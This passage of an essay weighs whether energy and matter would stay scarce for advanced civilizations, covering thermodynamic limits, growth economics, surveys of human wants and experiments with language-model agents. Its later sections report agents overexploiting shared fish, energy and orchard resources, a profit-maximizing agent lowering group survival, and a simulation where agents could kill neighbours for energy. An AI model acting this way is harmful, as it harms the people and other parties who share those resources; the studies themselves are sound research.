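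Dyson called the dispute a "friendly battle" in the abstract of a colloquium talk, NASA's *Life in the Universe*. He came to think that both sides could be right. Dyson's *Is Life Analog or Digital?* defines life as a material system that can acquire, store, process and use information. He thought such a system could not last forever if it was digital but might if it was analog. An analog memory could be something like the angle between two stars, which might record more and more digits as the universe expanded. This reply is interesting for a universe that cools without limit, but it helps little if dark energy is constant, because noise at a fixed temperature limits how finely anyone can read an angle or anything else.

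### Whether it pays to wait for a colder sky

Using energy now might seem foolish if the sky will be so much colder later. Sandberg and colleagues use this idea to explain why we see no aliens. Their aestivation hypothesis, named after the way some animals sleep through the hot season, is that early civilizations have already gathered their raw materials and are now dormant, waiting for the universe to cool.

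The claimed gain follows from the Landauer limit. In about 1.4 trillion years the temperature of the sky will fall from 2.7 K to its minimum of 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K. That is a factor of about 10³⁰, so a joule saved until then would allow 10³⁰ times as many erasures. The observable universe has about 10²⁸ times the mass of the Earth. On these figures, the Earth's mass-energy, if saved until then, would allow more computation than the mass-energy of the whole observable universe would if used today.

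Sandberg and colleagues do not expect anyone to achieve the full 10³⁰-fold gain. A working computer is warmer than the sky around it unless it works extremely slowly. One the size of a supercluster of galaxies, running near the minimum temperature, would have to pause for about 100 quadrillion years after each erasure. Their more realistic machine runs at 10⁻⁸ K, the temperature below which tunnelling replaces heat as the main cause of errors. That is about 270 million times colder than today's sky, so the gain would be about 270 million. The ordinary matter of a supercluster could then power about 10⁹³ erasures.

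Bennett and colleagues dispute Sandberg and colleagues' assumption that the heat from erasing a bit must go into the sky. Erasing a bit moves disorder out of the memory, and that disorder could go into anything the civilization owns that isn't yet as disordered as it could be. Physicists call this shortfall in disorder negentropy and measure it in bits. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of memory, at any time and whatever the temperature of the sky.

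Suppose the civilization owns a hot tank and a cold tank. It can run an engine between them to power the erasure of bits, putting the waste heat into the cold tank, until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase this way depends only on how much more disorder the tanks can absorb. The heat stays in the tanks, so when the sky is colder, the civilization can run a second engine between the tanks and the sky. Using the tanks' temperature difference today does not reduce that later gain. The civilization loses part of the gain only if it lets heat escape into the sky too early.

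Waiting therefore helps only a civilization that has already taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it to a uniform temperature. Bennett and colleagues confirm that in this case the number of further erasures rises in inverse proportion to the final temperature of the sky, as Sandberg and colleagues said. But today's universe, with its hot stars and cold planets, is far from a uniform temperature.

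The physics supports Bennett and colleagues on the main question. Sandberg told them their summary of his argument was fair, and their objection uses only standard thermodynamics. But their own model is crude. It requires extremely good insulation and ignores the thinning of the background radiation as space expands, and they say it's unclear whether a more realistic model would give any reason to wait, even at the end.

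Bennett and colleagues observe that a falling background temperature gives advanced agents a further reason to control as much of the universe as possible, including the parts that look worthless. A lump of rock at the same temperature as its surroundings can do no work now, but once the sky has cooled it could help to power a computer, or contain radiation that helps to power one.

### Whether attainable value is finite

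Sandberg and Manheim argue that a civilization could not get unlimited value from limited computation, whatever it valued. They assume that nothing travels faster than light, that nobody can violate the laws of thermodynamics, and that minds obey the laws of physics. They also assume that value depends either on the physical state of the world or on what physical brains can conceive, and they count only the value that a decision can affect.

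A finite region with finite energy has a finite number of distinguishable states. Choosing between states means ranking them, and a finite ranking has only a finite number of steps from the worst state to the best.

One objection is that some things seem infinitely better than others. Many people would not trade a human life for any number of bananas. Sandberg and Manheim answer that when supplies are finite, finite numbers can express even this kind of preference. Suppose the universe has room for at most nine each of three goods, and an agent would give up any number of Bs for one A, and any number of Cs for one B. Let an A count for 100 points, a B for 10 and a C for 1. Nine Bs and nine Cs then come to 99, which is still less than one A. With room for M of each good, weights of 1, M + 1 and (M + 1)² always work. (Their paper gives the last weight as M² + 1, which is slightly too small,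 but the argument survives the correction.)

Very small probabilities cause more trouble. Someone who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance of a prize, however small, must value the prize without limit. Sandberg and Manheim say that a rational agent should ignore a chance so small that no possible evidence could convince it that the prize had arrived. Since the universe can supply only finite evidence, there is a smallest probability worth considering. I find this argument less secure than counting states because it relies on a rule of reasoning that others can reject.

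Sandberg and Manheim list several ways to escape the conclusion. The most direct is that undiscovered physics might give access to infinite matter, energy or computation. They can't rule this out, but they point out that relativity and quantum mechanics both tightened the limits on what is possible. Even a slight chance of infinite value would outweigh every finite consideration in a calculation of expected value, as in Pascal's wager. They reply that the usual case for maximizing expected value relies on gambles that people can repeat or hedge, and nobody can do either with the laws of nature. Other escapes are to count value in places that nobody can affect, to adopt a decision theory in which choices matter beyond their causal effects, or to deny that outcomes are comparable. They don't call any of these escapes unreasonable.

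Most of these escapes do not change how scarce energy and matter are. An agent that places infinite value on a cathedral still has a finite amount of energy to build it with. Only new physics, among the escapes listed, could increase the supply.

### How far the limits lie above anyone's needs

Although the maximum is finite, an agent with an insatiable goal does best by using all the matter it can get. Sandberg and Manheim mention the extreme case of a badly designed AI that wants only to store the largest possible number in its own memory. Each additional bit would roughly double the largest number it could store, so the last kilogram would be worth more to it than all the earlier ones together.

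For an agent with a satiable goal, the limits may be so remote that they never matter. A human body gives off heat at up to about 200 watts, according to a figure Krauss and Starkman take from Dyson. Eight billion people at that rate would use less than one part in 200 trillion of the Sun's output, even with no improvement in efficiency. Although Krauss and Starkman are pessimistic about life lasting forever, they think the energy available could support creatures with metabolisms like ours for more than 10⁵⁰ years.

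Steady growth would quickly use up even the largest efficiency gain claimed in the aestivation debate, a factor of 10³⁰. If a civilization's demand for bit erasures grew by 2 per cent a year, that gain would last about 3,500 years.

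## Economic models: growth against a fixed stock of resources

Steady growth uses up a supply of energy as quickly as it uses up gains in efficiency. In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Thomas Murphy puts humanity's present power use at 18 trillion watts and assumes it grows by 2.3 per cent a year, roughly the pace of the past century. At that rate, power use rises tenfold every hundred years. Reaching the Sun's total output would take a little over 13 tenfold increases, so humanity would need all of it in about 1,300 years. Dutil and Dumas (2007), in *Sustainability*, assume growth of 2 per cent and get 1,533 years.

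Superintelligent machines could reach the limit much sooner. In a 2018 analysis on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman suggests that a robotic economy with plenty of untapped minerals and energy could double its equipment in months, or even in the weeks or days that some living things take to double. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fits two million years of world output with three modes of growth (hunting, farming and industry), each about a hundred times faster than the one before. He takes this as weak evidence that a new mode might appear within a century, with output doubling in days.

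| Growth in power use | Time to match the sunlight reaching Earth | Time to match the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent a year | 466 years | 1,533 years |
| 2.3 per cent a year | about 400 years | about 1,300 years |
| Doubling every year | 13 years | 44 years |
| Doubling every month | 13 months | 44 months |

Even a huge addition to the supply delays the limit only briefly. A thousand extra Suns would supply a civilization growing at 2.3 per cent a year for another 300 years, and one doubling every year for another ten years.

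Murphy offers his projection to show that such growth cannot continue, and he doesn't expect anyone to attempt it. On Earth, waste heat alone from such growth would bring the surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He also notes that growth in energy use has slowed over the past 50 years, and that past growth owed much to a rising population and fossil fuels. The table therefore shows how much time is available if someone keeps wanting more, but not whether anyone will.

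### Expansion beyond one star

A civilization that outgrew its star could send ships to others, but the speed of light limits how fast that would add to its supply. Ships that leave in all directions at speed v have reached a sphere of radius vt after t years. The volume V of that sphere, and its growth rate, are

V = (4/3)π(vt)³ and (dV/dt)/V = 3/t

Faster ships reach more stars, but the volume reached still grows by a smaller percentage each year, and that percentage doesn't depend on the ships' speed. It is 3 per cent a year after a century of expansion, 0.3 per cent after a thousand years and 0.0003 per cent after a million.

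After about 130 years of expansion, demand that grows by 2.3 per cent a year is growing faster than the volume the ships have reached. It takes longer to exceed the supply, because the early expansion brings in far more energy than the civilization needs. Suppose a civilization already uses all the Sun's light, its ships travel at the speed of light, and every star they pass is as bright as the Sun. Suppose also that there are about four stars per thousand cubic light years, as in our neighbourhood. On these generous assumptions, demand exceeds supply in less than 700 years, when the ships have passed some five million stars. A civilization whose demand doubled every year would never have a surplus, because it would need the light of about 18 Suns by the time its first ship reached the nearest star.

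Nick Szabo noted on his blog, Unenumerated (2009), that emigration into space cannot keep up with exponential population growth. Growth could last much longer if it were slow enough. If power use rose from today's level to the whole output of the Milky Way over a million years, it would grow by an average of only about 0.006 per cent a year.

### Whether value can grow without more energy or matter

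Economic growth is growth in the value of what people produce, and value can rise without using more resources. A better film, for example, need not use more electricity than a worse one. Hanson and the writer Holden Karnofsky have both argued that this cannot sustain growth in the long run. In *Limits to growth*, Hanson (2009) calculated that an economy doubling every 15 years would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in 10,000 years. Our galaxy, which holds most of the mass within a million light years, has about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Each atom would have to support an economy equal to that of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes this calculation to argue that we should expect growth rates close to zero.

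In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky argued that even economic growth of a few per cent a year is too fast to last, because there aren't enough atoms. At 2 per cent, the economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years, or several of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. The atom count used here is probably too high, since the galaxy's stars contain nearer 10⁶⁸, but with the lower count the limit would arrive only about 230 years sooner.

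The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2009) that "economics is about value, not matter". He asked how a shortage of atoms could stop people from having everything they want if they accept vivid virtual goods in place of real ones. In a follow-up there, he imagined a universe containing one person and one really good virtual reality machine, in which that person is a god. The number of atoms in the galaxy would hardly matter to that person.

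In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky responds by working out how good the virtual goods would have to be. He allows that one person could in principle have an experience worth $10⁸⁵, about 10⁷¹ times what the world now produces in a year. Someone who valued the experience that highly and was neutral about risk would accept a gamble with a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of it and near-certain death otherwise. If everyone who has ever lived took the gamble, they would almost certainly all die.

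Karnofsky then supposes that the best second of a person's life is worth as much as a year of world output, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person for whom every second of a year is that good. At 2 per cent annual growth, the economy would have to produce this much value after about 9,000 years. (He says 9,150, but he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) Another 1,200 years of growth would require each person's year to be about 20 billion times better still.

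Physics doesn't rule out preferences as steep as these. A memory of 240 bits has more than 10⁷² possible states, so even a tiny mind could rank 10⁷¹ grades of experience. But nothing in human preferences suggests anyone would care that much about the difference between good experiences and better ones, and Karnofsky acknowledges that he has no mathematical proof.

Economic growth is also hard to measure over long periods. As the economist Philip Trammell told Epoch AI, "real GDP is not a quantity". Statisticians calculate each year's growth at the prices of the time and multiply the results together. Over centuries in which most goods are new, the resulting figure no longer measures an amount of anything. Karnofsky avoids this problem by defining growth as an increase in whatever is truly valuable, but no statistic can measure how fast that has grown.

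The atom argument is convincing against thousands of years of growth at 2 per cent. It is weaker as an argument for scarcity, because growth could end with everyone content. Energy would be a free good if Caplan's god in the machine needed only a few kilowatts and would gain nothing from more, but it would be scarce if a larger computer would give him a better world. Caplan doubted that people would care whether a simulation was accurate down to the microscopic level, but this is a guess about demand, which counting atoms cannot test.

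### What happens to the price of energy

Murphy tests whether an economy could keep growing without more physical resources by asking what energy would cost. He supposes that half of all economic activity depends on physical resources when their supply stops growing, while the rest expands fast enough for the whole economy to grow tenfold each century. The physical share would fall to 5 per cent after 100 years and 0.5 per cent after 200, making food, energy and materials almost free relative to incomes. Murphy finds this ludicrous for things that nobody can live without, because one person could afford to buy the whole supply and raise the price. He concludes that growth in the rest of the economy would have to stop too.

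But a necessity can be cheap if there is more of it than people want, as drinking water is in a wet country. A good's price depends on what someone would pay for the last unit, so Murphy's argument works only if the last unit of energy is still worth having. His buyer would also have to outbid other people who had grown just as rich.

Economists have a standard way to work out the price and income of a fixed resource when everything else becomes plentiful. Let R be the quantity of the resource, M the quantity of everything machines can produce, and Y total output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one can replace the other: if R becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to M, producers cut the ratio of R to M by about σ per cent. If σ is the same at all quantities, output is

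Y = [aR^ρ + (1 − a)M^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The constant a sets how important the resource is. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = R^a × M^(1−a).) In a competitive market each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. Multiplying that by the quantity of each input gives its total income, and dividing one income by the other gives

(income from R)/(income from M) = [a/(1 − a)] × (M/R)^((1−σ)/σ)

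If σ is below one, the exponent is positive, so the ratio rises without limit as machines multiply and the resource stays fixed. The owners of the resource end up with nearly all income. Economists call this income resource rent. If σ is one, the exponent is zero and the shares never change. If σ is above one, the exponent is negative and the resource's share tends to zero. The table starts from a resource share of 5 per cent.

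| Elasticity of substitution | Resource's share after M grows 1,000-fold | Resource's share after M grows a billion-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 per cent | over 99.99 per cent |
| 0.8 | 23 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 1 | 5 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 1.25 | 1.3 per cent | 0.08 per cent |
| 2 | 0.17 per cent | 0.0002 per cent |

The resource can become more expensive even as its share of income becomes tiny. With an elasticity of 2, a thousandfold increase in M multiplies output by about 900 and the price of the resource by 30, so the resource's share falls because output grows faster than its price. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same increase raises the price almost 400-fold, and output can never exceed 20 times its starting level however many machines there are.

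So the fixed resource stays scarce at every elasticity in the table. But this follows from the formula, in which an extra unit of R always increases output. The model can show how valuable a resource would be to people who always have a use for more of it, but not that such people will exist.

### Which elasticity is plausible

History suggests that people find substitutes for most things. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), Trammell cites the moves from animal power to coal, oil, gas and solar energy, and farming methods that use less and less land. Mining is only 1.2 per cent of the American economy. He argues that a product in fixed supply rarely comes to dominate an economy, because the more expensive it gets, the more people will spend on finding substitutes.

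In these examples, one source of energy replaces another, or fertilizer and machinery replace land. Replacing energy and matter in general is harder. Machines are made of matter and run on energy, so once a civilization is using all it can reach, M can grow only through better designs. Better designs can save a great deal, but in many uses the savings are already close to their limit. Murphy notes that electric motors are 80 to 90 per cent efficient and that LEDs are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light.

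The elasticity probably starts above one, while engineers still have large savings to find, and falls below one as those savings run out. Computing could become many orders of magnitude more efficient before it reaches the Landauer limit, whereas smelting and transport have much less room to improve. New products could keep the elasticity high if they gave people more value from the same energy, which depends partly on how steep preferences can be. The formula holds σ constant for convenience, but there is no good reason to expect it to stay constant over a billionfold change.

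Existing estimates of elasticities are little help. Most measure how well machines replace workers, and they cover changes of a few per cent or a few times over in economies like today's. Elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods, because people need time to change their equipment and habits. The data are poor even for ordinary consumer goods. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked two economists in June 2026 what would be scarce after artificial general intelligence. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, replied that economists don't know how consumer demand responds to prices and need a "Manhattan Project for data" to find out.

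### Full automation and the goods machines cannot make

In the simplest model of full automation, machines can do anything workers can, and both need a resource in fixed supply, such as energy. If the elasticity of substitution between the resource and the combined workforce of people and machines is one, and the resource earns 5 per cent of income, a thousandfold increase in that workforce multiplies the resource's price by about 700. Wages fall by 29 per cent because each worker has much less of the resource to use. Output still rises enormously, but the owners of machines and of the resource receive almost all of it.

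Other models treat labour as the fixed resource. *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2023) divides production into many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, with an elasticity of substitution below one. A constant fraction of the remaining tasks becomes automated each year, so automation approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it. As machine-made goods become plentiful, the few tasks that still need people become more valuable, which raises wages. But crowding the same number of workers into fewer tasks lowers wages.

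Which effect is larger depends on the speed of automation. If working hours are constant, Bond and Kremens's production function implies that labour's share of income holds up in the long run as long as the fraction of remaining tasks automated each year is no more than (1 − σ) times the growth rate of capital. With an elasticity σ of 0.5 and capital growing by 4 per cent a year, the limit is 2 per cent of the remaining tasks a year. They estimate that automation in the United States is currently too slow for all income to end up going to capital. The comparison with energy is imperfect, because capital in their model can grow forever without running short of fuel or materials. Still, the model shows that an input can keep a large share of income even when the economy needs it for almost no tasks.

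Imas thinks human involvement could stay scarce. He means goods and services that people value partly because a person provided them, such as a diagnosis from a doctor who stays to offer support, even if machines do the rest of the doctor's work. In one of his experiments, people could spend real money on an art print made by either a person or an AI. They would pay much more for the human print when it was the only copy than when there were 500, but the number of copies made no difference to the price of the AI print.

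Trammell's essay contains a formula that shows how far this could go. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L the quantity of human-made ones, and let a person's satisfaction be

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Suppose L stays at 1 while K grows. Although machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods only 1, the share of income people spend on machine-made goods falls from 48 per cent when K is 5 to about 1 per cent when K is 10. By then one more machine-made good is worth almost nothing to them, so the energy used to make it is close to a free good. People would still compete, but for concert tickets and doctors' time. This is the best economic case for an end to energy scarcity, and it requires only that people eventually have enough of what machines make.

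Forethought's essay also gives reasons why they might not. Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000, who could have predicted that people would tire of extra horses, cheese and yurts and eventually spend nearly all their money on singers. A thousand years later, people still spend almost none of their money on singers, because inventors kept creating new things to buy. Something similar may be happening with computing. Trammell jokes to Patel that Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing, means that the value of computation halves every 18 months. Yet Patel says that renting an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, costs more than it did three years ago, because better AI models have made computing more useful.

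Human-made goods also take time to enjoy, and people's time is limited, so someone might turn down even a free concert if machines offered something far better. Trammell therefore expects human-made goods to slow but not stop the fall in labour's share of income.

Some uses of energy would stay valuable even if everyone had more of it, because they are contests in which the result depends on how much each side has relative to its rivals. If a company's sales depend on its share of all advertising, doubling everyone's advertising halves the value of each advertisement, and advertising keeps the same share of the economy however cheap it gets. If the larger army always wins, an extra unit of military strength can be worth as much after a vast build-up as before it.

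Finally, even a few people with unlimited uses for energy could keep its price up. Trammell's example is a utilitarian who wants to create as many happy artificial minds as possible, each of which is worth as much to her as the last. Such people have more reason to save than those who already have all they want, so their share of wealth would grow. If they began with a thousandth of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 5 per cent a year while everyone else's grew by 3 per cent, they would own half of everything in about 360 years.

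Imas doubts that many people want wealth for its own sake. He notes that great industrialists have tended to spend their money on projects such as libraries, and that the reward for saving would fall if most people had enough. Trammell replies that some people have always wanted to keep accumulating, but their heirs squandered the fortune or their foundations spent it. Heirs and foundations seem a weak check on accumulation in a future where owners might not die, though neither economist has evidence of how such owners would behave.

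### Interest rates when local resources run out

The demand for energy also affects whether anyone would pay to fetch more from other stars. Shulman's analysis on Reflective Disequilibrium starts from the interest rate, which is what an investor could earn by investing within the solar system instead. Those returns could be enormous while the solar system still has unused minerals and sunlight, because robots can build more robots. An investor who can double a stock of machines every six months has little reason to wait decades for a probe to reach another star.

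Once local resources are in use, growth slows, and the interest rate depends mainly on how patient investors are. Distant stars then become much more attractive to investors. On Shulman's figures, a Dyson swarm around a star like the Sun would collect at least 10¹⁵ times as much energy each year as it took to send a probe there. Suppose for simplicity that investors value a joule collected there as much as one at home. If the energy starts to arrive after T years and the interest rate is r, the mission breaks even when 10¹⁵/r = (1 + r)^T.

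| Yearly interest rate | Longest wait that still pays |
|---|---|
| 3 per cent | about 1,290 years |
| 10 per cent | about 390 years |
| 100 per cent (doubling every year) | about 50 years |
| 300 per cent (doubling every six months) | about 24 years |

At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe would take about 42 years to reach the nearest star, and its first message home would take another four. The mission would lose money at an interest rate of 300 per cent, be barely profitable at 100 per cent and be extremely profitable at today's rates.

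A joule near another star is worth less to people who stay at home. Shulman expects them to benefit mainly from information, such as research results, designs and entertainment. Shipping energy or materials back would waste much of what the probe collected, though very slow transport would waste less. But even if investors valued the energy collected at a billionth of what it would be worth at home, they would still break even after waiting about 590 years at 3 per cent interest, or 170 years at 10 per cent.

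Lower interest rates would also raise the price of resources people already own. If an asteroid or a patch of sunlight earns the same rent every year for ever, it is worth ten years' rent when the interest rate is 10 per cent and a thousand years' rent when it is 0.1 per cent. Anyone who expects rates to fall that far has a strong reason to buy or claim such resources beforehand.

All of these returns depend on the investors' property rights lasting. Shulman points out that even the most patient investor must allow for the risk of losing the investment, so a wealth tax of 2 per cent a year, or an equal risk of confiscation, means discounting future income by at least 2 per cent a year. The settlers might also keep what they find and treat the solar system as another trading partner. Everyone at home would then gain from the colony whether or not they had helped pay for it, so each might leave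 the funding to others. A large government could still think the voyage worth funding, and wealthy people might pay for one to go along and own part of the new system.

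## Observation and experiment: what happens to demand when resources grow or run short

Fetching energy from another star is worthwhile only if somebody still has a use for it. Step 2 of the argument is that at least one agent could always use more energy and matter. Economic models cannot settle this, because their formulas already assume an answer. Evidence about existing agents helps a little. Historians know how people behaved when energy became far cheaper, and psychologists have asked people how much they want. Since 2024, researchers have also put language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, into small simulated worlds where food or energy can run out.

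### When a resource becomes cheap

Artificial light is an unusually well-documented case. *Seven centuries of energy services* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2006) traces its price and use in the United Kingdom from 1300 to 2000. In 2000, light cost less than one three-thousandth of what it had cost in 1800. Average income was 15 times as high, but light use per person was 6,500 times as high, and total use was 25,000 times as high.

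Much of the fall in price came from better lamps, which give more light for the same energy. According to Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom*, lighting became nearly 1,400 times as efficient between 1300 and 2000. Even if all of that gain came after 1800, 6,500 times as much light would still have taken more than four times as much energy per person, so better lamps did not reduce the energy people used for lighting.

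When greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people respond by using more of it, economists call the effect rebound. Rebound explains only part of the growth in lighting use, because people also became richer and fuel became cheaper. Fouquet and Pearson's *Long Run Trends in Energy Services, 1300-2000* (2005) had already described falling costs and rising use for heating, power and transport. Visualizing Energy's *Long run consumption and price of energy services in the United Kingdom* concludes that efficiency across British energy services saved energy in the long run, though less than one might expect.

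The lighting figures also suggest satiation. Multiplying price by quantity shows that a person in 2000 spent at most about twice as much on light as a person in 1800, out of an income 15 times as large, so light's share of income fell to about a seventh of its earlier level. People kept finding uses for more light, but they chose to spend most of their extra income on other things.

Demand for some goods has almost stopped growing. People in rich countries eat few extra calories when their incomes rise, because their appetites are limited. They do switch to meat, though, and an animal eats several calories of feed for each calorie of meat it yields, so demand for farmland can keep rising after people stop eating more. Energy use per person in the United States peaked in the 1970s and has since fallen by roughly a fifth. Part of that fall came from moving factories abroad, but cars, fridges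 and furnaces also became more efficient, and most households didn't need more fridges.

Computing may be a case of new products reviving demand. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that the price of using a language model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell by more than 99 per cent between November 2022 and October 2024, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (word fragments). Data centres used more electricity over the same period. The International Energy Agency estimated that their use had grown by about 12 per cent a year to about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and projected that it would more than double by 2030.

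This looks like the history of lighting, only faster, but the comparison is loose because only part of a data centre's electricity goes to AI, and companies build data centres for expected as well as current demand. The price is also for a fixed quality of answer, and most users have moved to better models that do far more computing per question. Still, if cheap answers had satisfied everyone, the industry would have needed fewer chips and less power by now.

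### How much people say they want

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, tested that textbook claim. They asked 7,860 people in 42 community samples how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. Participants chose among hypothetical lotteries with prizes that rose in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion, enough to make the winner the richest person in the world at the time. Every lottery had the same odds, so anyone with unlimited wants should have chosen $100 billion.

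Most people did not want as much money as they could get. In 86 per cent of the countries, a majority chose $10 million or less, and in some countries $1 million or less. The share who wanted as much as possible ranged from 8 to 39 per cent across countries. These people tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence. Their share did not depend on a country's level of economic development.

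Some economists objected that better evidence already existed. According to CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, they cited work by Richard Easterlin and colleagues that used an American survey from 1975 to 1991. That work seemed to show new wants replacing old ones as people grew richer. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno re-examined the survey data, which cover 11,865 people, and argue that the earlier conclusion rested on highly selective subsets.

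The lottery question is better evidence of limited wants than of unlimited ones. Turning down a free $100 billion suggests that a person has enough, although a few people may have wanted to avoid seeming greedy. Those who accept it show only that they consider more money no worse than less, because they didn't have to give up anything for the last billion.

The prizes were also in today's money, which can't buy a thousand extra years of life, a planet, or a copy of oneself to explore another galaxy. People who would be content with $10 million in 2022 might want much more once such things were for sale.

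Even so, the amounts most people chose are tiny compared with the resources in question. Giving $10 million to each of 8 billion people would take $80 quadrillion, or about 700 times what the world produces in a year. A Dyson swarm around the Sun would supply about 20 trillion times the power humanity uses now. If everyone chose as the majority in this survey did, and prices stayed roughly similar to today's, nearly all of that power would go unused.

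Studies of income and well-being suggest that more money still matters to most people as they get richer, but each extra dollar matters less. In 2023 Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers reanalysed data from about 33,000 employed Americans, who had reported how they felt at random moments through a phone app. Average happiness rose roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain. Happiness levelled off at around $100,000 a year only among the unhappiest fifth or so.

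If happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income, people would always gain something from having more. But an extra dollar would be worth a thousand times less to someone with $10 million a year than to someone with $10,000. Energy would therefore stay scarce in the economist's sense, but people that rich would have very little reason to fight over it. We can't tell from the data whether the pattern would continue at incomes a million times higher. The data also compare people with different incomes, so they don't prove that money caused the differences in happiness.

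### Goods that growth cannot supply

No amount of production can satisfy everyone who wants to be ahead of other people. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things whose value to their owner depends on having more or better ones than others have. He compared competing for them to watching a parade in a crowd. One person who stands on tiptoe sees better, but if everyone does, nobody's view improves and they all get sore feet.

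Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tested how common these wants are in a 1998 survey of 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. In one question, respondents chose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, the respondent earned $50,000 a year and other people earned $25,000. In the second, the respondent earned $100,000 and other people earned $200,000. About half preferred the first world, giving up half their real income to be ahead. Far fewer chose to be ahead on holidays, and most preferred a longer break even if everyone else's was longer still.

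The sample was small and came from one university, and respondents had nothing at stake in their answers. But the contrast between income and holidays suggests that people care about rank much more for some goods than for others. If two rich families (or two civilizations) compare themselves by the size of their telescopes, each will want more energy whenever the other gets more, and no supply will ever be enough for both. Competing at chess instead would take hardly any energy, though the title of champion would be just as scarce. Positional wants therefore guarantee that people will compete for something, but not necessarily for energy or matter.

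### Language models with a shared supply

In experiments with AI agents, researchers can change the supply of a resource and hold everything else fixed. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known early example. In its fishing scenario, five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The catches then become public, the agents discuss them, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the agents catch 50 tons from a full lake, or 10 each, the lake is full again the next month. If they leave fewer than 5 tons, the stock collapses permanently.

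Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two equivalent problems, a pasture and a river that factories pollute. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs. Most of the others never managed it, and several ruined the resource in the first month. When a newcomer instructed to maximize its own profit joined a group of four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33.3 per cent.

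Poor foresight seems to have been the main cause. Agents survived longer when they could predict how others would act, and even longer when the prompt told them to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Overfishing went against the agents' own interest, since an agent that takes 20 tons once and then nothing ends up with far less than one that takes 10 tons every month.

Newer models still make this mistake. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, gave four copies of a model the job of keeping their own electricity supply going. The agents could draw on a shared reserve with a capacity of 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh), but they could not talk to one another. With S kWh in the reserve, it gained

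rS(1 − S/60)

in each round. This is largest when the reserve is half full, at 15r kWh. The agents together needed 11 kWh a round from the reserve, and the researchers changed only r. The table gives the average shortfall of the reserve, over 24 rounds, below the level at which it refilled fastest.

| Most the reserve could regain in a round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
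| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 0 | 0.5 per cent | 0 |
| 10 kWh | 13 per cent | 24 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 9.17 kWh | 39 per cent | 46 per cent | 58 per cent |

When the reserve refilled most slowly, the agents practically emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. They could have avoided this by switching off a little of their own equipment or sharing more of their daytime surplus power. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely selfish users would have preserved the reserve if they had cared enough about later rounds. More reasoning effort cut the average shortfall from 46 to 10 per cent for the Gemini model but did not help the other two.

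The three models in the table are fairly small, and stronger ones do better but still don't solve the problem. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) describes a simulated orchard in which apples regrow only if the agents leave some on the trees. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the most capable models at the time, worked out that it should wait and kept the orchard going much longer than the others. The rest, including GPT-6-Sol, performed about as badly as a simple program that eats every apple it can reach. In every trial, whatever the model, the agents eventually ate the last apple.

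Larger groups make restraint harder. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three language models write strategies for sharing a resource, with instructions to make some selfish and others public-spirited. A heavy user takes twice as much as a restrained one, but in a group of 64 this reduces the stock left to regrow by less than 2 per cent, and nearly all the damage falls on others. The researchers then simulated 512 people who tended to copy whichever strategies had earned more. In the larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up with poor results.

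### Attacking, trading and making laws

Agents in a fishing game can compete only by catching more fish, but other simulations let them fight. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapted Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents wander a grid looking for food. The agents used energy whether they moved or stayed still, died when it ran out, and could share energy or kill a neighbour to take its supply. The prompt explained these rules but gave the agents no goal.

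Agents reproduced and shared where energy was plentiful. Once GPT-4.1-mini agents had ample energy and the population had reached its permitted limit, they mostly stayed where they were, as if they had enough, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

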